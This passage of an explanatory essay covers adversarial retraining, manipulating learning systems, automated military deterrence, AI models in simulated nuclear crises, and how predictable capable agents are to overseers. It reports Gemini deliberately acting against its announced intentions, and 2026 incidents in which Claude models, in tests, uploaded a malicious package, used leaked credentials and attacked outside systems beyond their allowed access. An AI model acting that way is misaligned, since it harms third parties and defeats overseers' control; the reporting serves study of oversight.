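An update can stop the latest exploit but make an earlier one work again. Suppose a drone and its enemy are playing rock-paper-scissors, and the developer always trains the drone's next version to beat the enemy's latest tactic. The enemy plays rock, so version 1 plays paper. The enemy changes to scissors, so version 2 plays rock. The enemy changes to paper, so version 3 plays scissors. The enemy goes back to rock, so version 4 plays paper. Each update beat the tactic it was made for, but version 4 is identical to version 1, so the drone is no harder to exploit than before.

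Neural networks can also forget earlier skills because retraining alters the weights that stored them. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) describes a wind-farm controller trained in alternation with programs that corrupted its sensor readings. By the ninth round, the controller had forgotten how to work with clean readings. The attacking programs forgot too, and later ones disrupted an expert controller less than the first had.

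Armies face the same problem when they move people and equipment to the newest threat. Harasym and colleagues note that Russia's attacks with conventional drones increased again while Ukraine was working on interceptors for the jets. If Ukraine had given up its older defenses, it would have been vulnerable to conventional drones again.

### Training against a growing population

Practicing against a pool of past opponents reduces forgetting. The *double oracle* method, introduced in 2003, builds such a pool systematically in games with a finite number of policies:

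1. Give each side a short list of policies.
2. Calculate the best mix for each side, as if the policies on the two lists were the only ones that existed.
3. For each side, search all possible policies for the best reply to the other side's mix.
4. Add these replies to the lists and go back to step 2. Stop when neither side can find a reply that improves its result.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both lists start with only rock. The best reply is paper, so both sides add it. With rock and paper on the lists, the best mix is to play paper every time, and the best reply to that is scissors. Once the lists contain all three, the best mix is a third of each, and no reply does better. This method stops after two additions because the lists keep the old tactics, whereas version-by-version retraining would cycle through the three moves forever.

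No army can search every possible policy for a drone. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced *policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO, which replaces the exact steps with approximations. The policies are usually neural networks. Each one plays against every opposing policy in a simulator, and the average scores go into a table. A program uses the table to choose a mix of policies for each side, and reinforcement learning then trains a new policy for each side against the other side's mix. With ten policies on each side, the table has 100 entries, and adding one more to each side means estimating another 21.

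*Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that algorithms inspired by PSRO have achieved leading results in a version of the board game Stratego and beaten human experts at the video game StarCraft. The StarCraft system used a related method called league training. *Reinforcement Learning* explains that some agents in a league train only to find weaknesses in the main agents, while others look for weaknesses across the whole population.

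#### When another round makes things worse

If developers stop early, as they must in any large game, they can end up with a more exploitable system than they started with. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three policies. The second beats the first by 1 point, the third beats the second by 2, and the first and third tie. A player with only the first policy has an exploitability of 1. The double oracle method adds the second policy and always plays it, because it beats the first. The player's exploitability then rises to 2, because the third policy, which the method has not yet added, beats the second by 2.

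To fix this, McAleer and colleagues choose the mix with the smallest worst-case loss against any possible opponent, including those not yet on the list. In the example, the player would use the first policy two thirds of the time and the second one third, which gives an exploitability of 2/3. The exact version of their method never makes a player more exploitable from one round to the next. The version for large games has no such guarantee, but in their experiments it usually avoided such increases.

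Population training also requires a lot of computing. *DiffFP* (2025) notes that larger populations bring diminishing returns and, when computing power is limited, can include poorly trained policies. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), in which language models write the policies as computer code, reports that the mix of opponents often concentrates on the single best recent one, so the next policy may be too specialized. Including the top five opponents encouraged more general policies.

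The population also contains only the opponents that the developers' own search found. The Go program trained over nine rounds against improving attackers still lost to an attacker trained separately.

### What frequent updates cost

A significant change may require new tests and, under some of the rules described earlier, another legal review. If each version needed 30,000 clean trials, weekly updates would require more than 1.5 million trials a year. If review takes 21 days, the army can still release a version every week by reviewing three at once, but each version will respond to what the enemy was doing at least three weeks earlier.

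Soldiers under attack may not wait for formal review. Schwennesen and colleagues found that Ukrainian units often use systems before review is complete, or modify them afterwards. Designers, volunteers, operators and commanders may all have contributed to the version used, so it can be unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong. Schwennesen and colleagues recommend placing legal and technical reviewers closer to the units and continuing to assess systems after deployment. They also warn other countries against copying Ukraine's tolerance for risk, since Ukraine is fighting for its survival.

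Frequent changes also leave different units with different versions. If 10 out of 100 depots miss an update, an enemy can still use last month's exploit against those 10. Some variety can limit the damage from a new exploit, but accidental variety creates combinations of hardware and software that nobody has tested. Schwennesen and colleagues report that Ukrainian crews often solve configuration problems through closed chat groups and AI language tools.

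Operators' knowledge can go out of date too. Guards at the depot may know that the drone slows before it turns, and plan their movements around that. After an update, it may turn at full speed. Retraining the guards for every version takes time, but if they aren't told what changed, they are less able to predict what the drone will do.

An army can reduce these drawbacks by making frequent changes only within limits it has already tested. It could change the drone's turning probabilities every night without altering the operating envelope or the recognition software. But correcting the drone's response to goats requires retraining the recognition software, the kind of update that takes the most testing.

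### Teaching a system the wrong lesson

Learning during a mission avoids the wait for an update, but lets the enemy supply some of the lessons. Suppose the drone learns to ignore false alarms. It estimates the chance that the next alarm at the north corner is real as:

(real alarms + 1) / (all alarms + 2)

The added numbers keep the estimate from starting at zero or one. The drone investigates as long as the estimate is at least 10 percent. If the drone has no earlier record, eight goats bring the estimate to exactly 10 percent, and a ninth brings it to 1/11, or about 9 percent. The intruder can then walk in while the drone ignores the alarm. A longer record makes this harder. If the drone had already seen 5 real alarms and 15 false ones, the intruder would need 39 goats.

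The drone's behavior changes in this example, but its learning rule does not. If the record of past alarms counts as part of the current situation, the learning drone is a fixed policy. An attacker can therefore train against it as the Go attackers trained against KataGo, but has to plan over many encounters instead of one. Some of the attacker's early actions may look like failures because they are meant to change what the drone does later.

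*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) builds this threat into training. In each of six rounds, the researchers freeze a learning rule and train an exploiter to gain as much as it can from a learner using that rule, over the learner's whole lifetime. The exploiter can see the learner's current policy and acts after the learner has updated. The researchers then improve the rule against a mixture of exploiters, copies of itself, simpler learners and fixed strategies. The games are small and abstract, and a real enemy would rarely see a drone's policy so clearly. But an enemy with a captured copy could train an exploiter in the same way.

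The poker agent faces a similar risk. It was trained on the assumption that most flawed opponents never change their habits, although it also practiced against earlier versions of itself that could adapt. A human opponent could bluff too often in small pots until the agent starts calling, then bet heavily with a strong hand.

People, too, can be steered if they learn by a predictable rule. When the Ukrainian unit that Laichter and Moroziuk visited set up its jamming system, Russian drones began flying around it. A defender who expects drones to avoid jammers could place the jammers so that the detour takes the drones past its guns.

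Armies can make a learning system harder to manipulate by limiting what it can learn. The depot drone could investigate at least one alarm in five at random, whatever it has learned, so that the north corner would never be completely safe for an intruder, however many goats had set off alarms there. The army could also have someone check each night's recordings before the drone learns from them. The reviewer would spot some of the goats, but the drone would adapt only after the review, not during the mission.

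## When does a predictable automated response deter, and when does it invite attack?

An intruder who knows exactly how a depot's defenses will respond may look for a way around them or decide not to come at all. Predictability can therefore help the defender through deterrence, which means persuading an opponent that an action would bring them more harm than benefit. Automation can make the response close to certain, but the enemy may still be able to avoid triggering it, or to trigger it at a time that suits them.

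### Commitment and chance

Many threats are hard to believe because carrying them out would hurt the side that made them. Suppose an army threatens to go to war if an enemy takes its depot. Losing the depot would do the army 3 units of harm, while going to war over it would do 8. Once the enemy has taken the depot, the army does better to accept the loss, and an enemy who knows this will ignore the threat.

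*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) proposes two ways around this problem. The first is commitment, in which the threatener gives up the option of backing down. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so the enemy has to expect a fight. In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window and the other sees this in time, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

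A computer that retaliates whenever an enemy crosses a line can deter attack because it will retaliate even when doing so no longer makes sense. For this to work, the enemy has to know about the computer and believe that it is switched on and that its owner won't switch it off. The last condition is hard to meet because any sensible owner wants a way to stop the machine if it makes a mistake, and an off switch also lets the owner back down.

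Schelling's other idea, the "threat that leaves something to chance", is meant for threats so terrible that nobody would carry them out on purpose. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) retell his example of two mountain climbers tied together. Neither can convincingly threaten to jump, since both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, where an accidental slip is more likely, and the other may give in to avoid a fall. The threatener only has to be willing to risk disaster.

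Chance can also make an oversized threat smaller, and Schelling devotes a separate chapter to this. Suppose an aggressor would gain 5 from seizing an island, and each side would lose 100 in a war. A 6 percent chance of war is enough to deter the aggressor, whose average result would be 0.94 × 5 − 0.06 × 100 = −1.3. If the aggressor attacks anyway, the defender's average loss from war is 6 instead of 100.

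### The Soviet Perimeter system

The best-known attempt to automate part of a nuclear response is the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone turned it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether the communications link to the country's leaders still worked. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. A launch still required that officer's order.

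Perimeter is a poor example of commitment in Schelling's sense, because a threat can deter only an enemy who knows about it, and the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret. The American analyst Bruce Blair described it publicly only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

Perimeter may have been more useful for reassuring Soviet leaders. Leaders who trust that retaliation will follow even if they are killed have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and did not report it to his superiors. Perimeter required actual explosions, so such a false alarm would not by itself have met its conditions. *Deterring or Spiralling?* (Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto, 2025) lists this kind of delegation as one of five ways to ensure that a country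 can still strike back. The others are to build more weapons, hide them, keep them moving or protect them in hardened silos.

### A known threshold and a random one

An article in Just Security warns that states could soon threaten automated attacks on anyone who violates their airspace or enters contested waters. Such a threat needs a threshold, and an opponent who knows the threshold can act just below it.

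Suppose automated guns defend a disputed strip of land. An aggressor who advances x kilometers gains x. If the advance crosses a threshold, the guns respond, and the aggressor loses the gain and incurs a penalty P. If everyone knows that the threshold is 10 kilometers, the aggressor can safely advance 9.9 kilometers. Raising P makes no difference, because the aggressor never incurs it.

Now suppose the defender draws the threshold at random, with every point between 0 and 10 equally likely, and keeps the result secret. An advance of x kilometers then triggers the guns with probability x/10, so the aggressor's average gain is:

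x(1 − x/10) − P(x/10) = x(10 − P − x)/10

With a penalty of 20, the aggressor's average gain is negative for every advance. With a penalty of 5, the average gain from an advance of x kilometers is x(5 − x)/10. The best advance is then 2.5 kilometers, with an average gain of 0.625.

| Penalty | Best advance (km) | Average gain | Chance of triggering the guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 40% |
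| 5 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 25% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 or more | None | 0 | 0% |

The random threshold deters by creating some chance of a war that neither side wants. With a penalty of 5, it cuts the aggressor's advance from almost 10 kilometers to 2.5, but one advance in four sets off the guns. Suppose the defender loses the land the aggressor takes if the guns don't fire, and W if they fire and start a war. The defender's average loss is then 0.75 × 2.5 + 0.25W, which is lower than 10 only if W is below 32.5. A defender who would lose more than that in a war does better to announce the threshold and give up the land.

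Even the penalty of 20 doesn't remove the danger, because it deters only people who know where they are and what they are doing. A lost patrol that wanders one kilometer into the strip has a 10 percent chance of setting off the guns, but would not have set them off under the known threshold.

An aggressor can also advance in small steps, which Schelling later called salami tactics. Suppose the aggressor keeps any land already taken, and the defender draws a new threshold for each step, measured from the aggressor's latest position. With a penalty of 5, 25 steps of 0.1 kilometers gain 1.225 on average, about twice as much as a single step of 2.5 kilometers. With a penalty of 20, even the smallest step loses on average.

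Randomness is much less useful against an enemy who wants the guns to fire. Decoys can draw fire from an automated battery, as they did from the Syrian crews in the Bekaa Valley. The enemy might also provoke a response to make the defender look like the aggressor, or to start a war while the defender's allies are busy elsewhere. A random threshold between 0 and 10 kilometers doesn't prevent this, because a decoy sent 10 kilometers into the strip always triggers a response. A third country or an armed group could also send the decoy.

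An enemy may also try to disable the response before attacking. Schwartz and Horowitz cite wargames in which some players had a secret way to hack the other side's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. An automated system that everyone knows about is an obvious place to look for such an exploit.

### Do automated threats frighten people?

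No country is known to have used an automated nuclear launch system to coerce another, so most of the evidence comes from surveys and games. Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. All respondents first read a version in which President Putin warns NATO against using missiles or strike aircraft, without mentioning nuclear weapons. They then read a version with an explicit nuclear threat, in which either Putin controlled the launch or an AI system would launch automatically.

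In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, 35 percent thought nuclear use was likely if NATO ignored the vague warning, compared with 56 percent if it ignored an explicit threat. People who read about the automated system put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more afraid of an accidental launch, by about 13 points. Twenty percent of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 11 percent of the other group.

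The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on people's willingness to defy the threat was no longer statistically significant.

In the third experiment, 117 members of Parliament read both explicit versions. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in each case, so automation did not make the threat more believable. Yet their support for defying Russia was about 9 points lower when the system was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down from a machine.

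These results are moderate evidence that automation can strengthen a threat, but the experiments treated the hardest problem as already solved. Respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real government would have to convince its enemy of this without revealing enough for the enemy to hack the system. A sealed record could prove, after a crisis, which threshold the government had chosen, but it wouldn't show beforehand that the system was connected to the guns.

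The Just Security article describes research suggesting that national security experts in a crisis may be less forgiving of an accidental attack by an AI-directed system than of a human error, such as mistakenly shooting down an aircraft. They may want to punish the rival for letting a machine decide. If so, automating a response makes accidents more dangerous, in addition to making the threat more frightening.

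#### Wargames with human players

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame of a conventional conflict in which both sides had autonomous systems. Players changed the systems' autonomy settings to show resolve, much like Schelling's driver who throws out the steering wheel in a game of chicken. But the systems' speed also led to escalation that the players had not intended. The study concludes that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. A single exploratory game can show that such escalation is possible, but not how often it would happen.

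Players may also care less about a rival's AI than these results suggest. In early 2023, CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* project ran crisis games as a randomized trial and found that how far the rival power had adopted AI had no observable effect on players' strategies. The trial tested a rival's general level of AI, though, and players might react differently to a specific announcement that a machine will fire at anyone who crosses a line.

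#### Leaders with a reputation for madness

In the "madman" strategy, a human version of the random threshold, a leader tries to seem reckless enough to carry out an irrational threat. Roseanne McManus's *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019) uses case studies of Hitler, Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi to argue that the most useful reputation is for extreme views on one issue. Such a leader is fairly predictable, because opponents know which issue to avoid. Schwartz's *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023) found in survey experiments that seeming mad gives leaders a limited advantage over foreign opponents but reduces their support at home.

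### AI models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the AI models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each model played 12 games against the other two. On each turn, each side announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Newer models have since replaced all three.

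GPT-5.2 was predictably restrained in games without a deadline, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate against it. It lost all four of those games against other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply near the end and won six out of eight, partly because its opponents still predicted restraint.

Gemini was the least predictable. Its actions matched its announcements only half the time, and it described its unpredictability as a deliberate tool. Opponents distrusted it, and it won only 4 of its 12 games. Claude won 8 games. Its actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time at low levels of conflict, but at middle levels it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time.

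In Payne's simulation, opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks for which the next move was observable. The simulation also included Schelling's element of chance by occasionally replacing a player's action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because the simulation replaced a less extreme action it had chosen.

These games are weak evidence about how governments would behave. Each pair of models played only a few games, and the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of its scenario. An article in War on the Rocks argues that researchers need to calibrate AI players, and the games they play, before relying on such results. The findings are more relevant to anyone thinking of letting a language model choose a response.

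Consistency matters for that purpose too. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios in many variations and asked each question five times. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the questions. For 24 percent, it chose a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The options appeared in a different order each time, which may explain a little of the variation, but checks found that the models only slightly favored particular places in the list.

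A model like that would produce a random response, but not a useful random threshold, because nobody chose its probabilities and they shift with details that a defender might not expect to matter. On average, the models chose nuclear options 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States in otherwise identical scenarios. If neither side knows the odds, they can deter an enemy only through a general fear that anything might happen.

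### Declare it, blur it or refuse to automate?

Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, makes the case for a declared and predictable response. He imagines a naval blockade of autonomous vessels that attack any foreign craft within a set distance, and compares four situations:

| | Defender has signaled clearly what the vessels will do | Defender has not |
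|---|---|---|
| Vessels work predictably | Tripwire deterrence | Single-side uncertainty |
| Vessels do not | Tripwire bluff | Brinkmanship deterrence |

Sacks considers tripwire deterrence the most stable kind because both sides know where the line is and what will happen to anyone who crosses it. The argument is convincing with respect to accidents. But an enemy can still anchor just outside the line, and a captain facing a blockade can't tell a working tripwire from a bluff without testing it. A blockade that attacked every approaching craft would also endanger fishing boats.

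Borrie makes a broader case for predictability in *Strategic Technologies* (2020), urging nuclear-armed states to clarify how they would use new weapons and to slow escalation in a crisis. A declared automated response may help with the first aim but work against the second, because it leaves leaders less time to correct a mistake.

The case for ambiguity rests mainly on the threshold calculation, in which a hidden threshold stops advances that a known one permits. The British surveys found that explicit threats worked better than a vague one, but the vague warning did not mention nuclear weapons at all, so the surveys did not test a clear threat with a hidden threshold. A defender could declare that it will respond and how severely while keeping the exact threshold secret, much as the 2018 American strategy combined firm commitments with unpredictable deployments. The calculation supports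 this only if the penalty is large and the defender can bear an accidental war, and few nuclear powers could bear an accidental nuclear war.

Others reject automating the decision at all. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of nuclear use, according to Jensen and colleagues. The American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that faster and stealthier missiles may leave too little time for people to decide, and that the United States might need an automated system of its own. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, quoted by Schwartz and Horowitz, see many uses for AI in nuclear forces but want a human always to decide on targets and launches. Cox and Williams have the stronger case, because hidden submarines and mobile launchers can protect a country's ability to retaliate without automating the decision.

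Whether an automated conventional response deters or invites attack depends on what happens when it goes off by mistake. If the depot's automated floodlights and sirens react to a goat, the army loses very little, so it can declare them openly and let them work without a person. A gun that shoots down incoming rockets can do more harm, but it has to act fast and its fire is limited to the rockets' path. Artillery that automatically shelled the enemy's camp whenever someone cut the fence would be a stronger threat than either, but it would also let anyone who cut the fence start a battle. The army should set the trigger for any declared response at a point where it can tolerate everything the enemy might do just short of it.

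## Are more capable AI agents harder for their overseers to predict?

A siren that sounds whenever someone cuts the depot's fence is easy for the army to predict. Suppose the army replaces it with an AI agent, a program that plans its own steps toward a goal, to protect the supplies. If the agent is better at this than its commander, it will sometimes do things the commander would never have thought of. An old argument about chess suggests that this is unavoidable, but that the commander may still be able to foresee the result.

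### The chess argument

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about something like the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying, "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers face this problem whenever they imagine a mind greater than their own.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online encyclopedia of ideas about AI, applies the point to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers played much worse, so they couldn't have predicted every move. But they knew it would try to win, and they could predict the result of its moves better than the moves themselves.

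The argument rules out only perfect prediction. Many chess positions have one obvious move, so an average player might guess 90 percent of Deep Blue's moves. But that player would have only about a 1.5 percent chance of guessing every move in a 40-move game (0.9⁴⁰), and the missed moves might be the ones that win the game. The argument also applies only to people working without a computer, as Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out. Anyone with a copy of an agent's software, its random seed and the same inputs can run the copy and see what it does, whether they are an overseer or an enemy who stole the copy.

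In a very simple setting, even a highly capable agent may not surprise its overseers. The best way to guard the depot's two stores with one drone is to choose the ammunition store three quarters of the time, and a more intelligent agent could not improve on that strategy.

An unskilled agent can also be hard to predict. Arbital describes a hypothetical program, RandomBlue, that picks each move at random, using the probabilities an observer would assign to Deep Blue's possible moves. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. An unexpected move is probably a strong one if Deep Blue makes it and a blunder if RandomBlue does. A commander who sees the depot drone suddenly leave the fence has to work out whether it has found a better course of action or made a mistake, and the turn may look the same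 in both cases.

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can confidently predict that you will arrive, even though you can't predict a single turn. For that, you have to know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, drives and plans well enough, and knows the city. A reader's comment below the essay adds that this isn't unique to intelligence. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on.

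### Yampolskiy's stronger claim

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns the chess argument into a proof by contradiction. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can precisely and consistently predict such a system's specific actions, even if they know its final goals.

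The proof is sound if "predict" means foreseeing every decision by thought alone. It doesn't exclude weaker kinds of prediction. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can beat chance and that people can typically predict a system's overall behavior without knowing the steps. He cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some physical processes are predictable on a large scale even though nobody can work out their details without simulating them.

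Yampolskiy also relies on Rice's theorem, which establishes that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a particular way. Engineers don't need such a method, because they can write a program so that they can prove what they need to know about it.

The weakest part of the paper is its conclusion that unpredictability will "forever" rule out completely safe AI. Safety depends on what a system can cause, not on whether anyone can list its moves. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a novice who plays a modern chess program and can't imagine everything it might do on the board, but knows it won't knock the board over. An agent with a drone, a radio and an internet connection can affect much more than a chess program can, so it is harder for its overseers to rule out outcomes.

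Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence between the system and the person predicting it. But a less competent system may also surprise people if it searches among options they rarely consider, according to an Arbital passage he quotes. The program that beat KataGo by surrounding rings of stones is an example, since it lost to human beginners.

### When the goal or the competence is in doubt

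The airport prediction depends on your friend both wanting to get you there on time and being able to. If the friend wants you to miss the flight, good driving makes you more likely to miss it. If the friend means well but has never driven in the city, you might end up anywhere.

Suppose the commander is 95 percent sure that the depot agent has the intended goal and 90 percent sure that it is competent enough to achieve that goal tonight. If these doubts are unrelated, the commander can be about 86 percent sure that the agent will do its job as intended (0.95 × 0.9). Making the agent perfectly competent would raise this only to 95 percent. The remaining doubt is about the goal, and a more capable agent would pursue a wrong goal more effectively.

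There was little doubt about Deep Blue's goal, because the rules of chess define winning. A trained agent's goal is harder to establish. For example, if developers reward an agent for every night without an alarm, it may learn to guard the fence well or to point its camera at the sky. Both habits would score well in a simulator where intruders are rare. Arbital suggests inferring an agent's goal from the results of its past actions, but this method can't distinguish between two goals that have led to the same results so far.

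Even overseers who correctly identify an agent's goal may learn little about the methods it will use. Yampolskiy notes that any desirable result can be reached in countless ways, most of which have harmful side effects. A passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport expects the friend to get there without running anybody over, and that expectation depends on beliefs about the friend's other values as well as the destination.

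### How consistent are current agents?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all four variants, the same five averaged 85.8 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. They could solve every group when given several chances, so they were able to answer the questions but did not do so reliably.

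These figures make the models look worse than they would in everyday use, because the researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five test models had gotten wrong. But small failure rates add up over a long job. If an agent gets each step right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 20 steps without an error only 54 percent of the time.

About 73 percent of the wrong answers in the exam involved visual perception, which is much of a depot drone's job. Some visual failures are consistent. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that eight models all failed the same 16 percent of its 2,876 questions in each of three runs, including 62 percent of the counting questions. A commander who knows that an agent can't count reliably can have a person count the intruders. That knowledge may no longer apply if a stronger agent replaces it. GPT-6 Astra, a newer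 model added to the benchmark later, scored below Qwen 3.8 Max, an otherwise weaker model, on recognizing colors and locating abstract concepts.

#### Reliability and capability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models as agents and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of new releases, while accuracy had risen much more. One of their measures runs each task several times and records the share of successes, p. The task's consistency score is:

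C = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 90 percent of the time scores 0.64. Agents that always fail and agents that always succeed both score 1, because an overseer can predict the result equally well in both cases.

*SO-Arena* (2026) also found only a loose link between performance and reliability, which it measured partly by changing the order of the answer options. The two most reliable of the 18 models it tested ranked sixth and eighth in performance.

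#### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Two drones can be equally inaccurate but differ in how easy they are to correct. Suppose one always lands 10 meters east of its pad, while the other lands 10 meters east half the time and 10 meters west the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100 square meters. The commander can correct the first by telling it to aim 10 meters farther west, but no fixed correction helps the second.

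Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this distinction to study the errors of language models:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the inconsistent part. The researchers call variance divided by total error *error-incoherence*. The first drone scores 0 because its error is all bias, and the second scores 1 because its error is all variance. The researchers used science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, and generally ran each one at least 30 times.

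The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. This could be because harder tasks take longer, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, though about as accurate. This is good evidence that length itself predicts erratic failure, but not that cutting an attempt short would prevent it.

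The effect of model size was mixed. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance.

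A model whose errors come more from variance isn't necessarily more erratic overall. Suppose a small model has an error of 40, with 30 from bias and 10 from variance, and a large one has an error of 10, with 4 from bias and 6 from variance. The large model's error-incoherence, the share of its error due to variance, is 60 percent and the small one's is 25 percent, but the large model's variance is lower. An overseer would predict the large model's answers better but find its remaining mistakes harder to predict. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

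### Can an agent forecast its own behavior?

An agent's own estimate of how well it will do is unreliable. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of resolving. Its estimates were useful for ranking the problems but badly wrong as probabilities. A commander could use such estimates to choose which of two missions to give an agent, but not to judge whether either is safe enough.

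Another experiment found that models did poorly even at ranking their own skills. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) asked models what percentage of 100 new questions of a given kind they would answer correctly. Given two visual skills, the models predicted a lower score for the one they were worse at in only 52 percent of pairs, barely better than chance. With different sample questions, this rose to between 58 and 68 percent. Predictions based on the average results of other models were right in 94 percent of pairs. An army with no test results for a new drone might therefore learn more from the records of similar drones than from the drone's own estimates.

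People can misjudge an agent's work too. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) describes experiments by Zhou and others on three older families of language models. Versions trained to follow instructions were right more often and answered more consistently when questions were reworded. But they also declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers, and people failed to notice some of these errors.

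### The 2026 cybersecurity incidents

The clearest recent case of developers failing to foresee their own agents' behavior involved Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve hidden text from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

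Claude Mythos 5 registered an account on PyPI, a public library from which most Python software is installed, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the exercise's fictional company. An unreleased research model concluded that it was working in a copy of the entire internet, then realized its mistake and stopped. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

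The developers knew the goal they had set, and Anthropic found no sign that the models pursued any other. In some cases the models tried to stop. But the developers did not foresee how far the models would go to achieve that goal. Anthropic's testing before release had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

The behavior was rare across all tests but common in certain circumstances. Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found three of the incidents, which involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. But when Anthropic later recreated the main features of the Mythos 5 case in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. An overseer who knew only the average rate would have expected almost nothing to go wrong, but knowing about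 these circumstances would have made the behavior fairly predictable.

Luck also played a part in the research model stopping its attack during the original run. When Anthropic restarted it from points in its record, the model usually continued the attack. A commander who had watched only the original run might have trusted the agent to stop itself.

Anthropic tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in the same simulation, and they took harmful actions about 30 percent of the time. That is a large improvement on 80 percent, but it makes the models' behavior harder to predict. An overseer who always predicts restraint will be wrong about 30 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for always predicting harm at the earlier rate. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to real systems because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly,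 that their surroundings were simulated.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions in a separate test, in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. This kind of behavior therefore did not require a connection left open by mistake.

### Where greater capability helps

A capable agent can be easier to predict because its overseer can tell it what to do. The original depot drone follows anything its software misclassifies as a person, and the commander has to learn from experience that it follows goats. An agent that understands the instruction "ignore animals" should ignore goats, dogs and donkeys, even if nobody tested it with donkeys.

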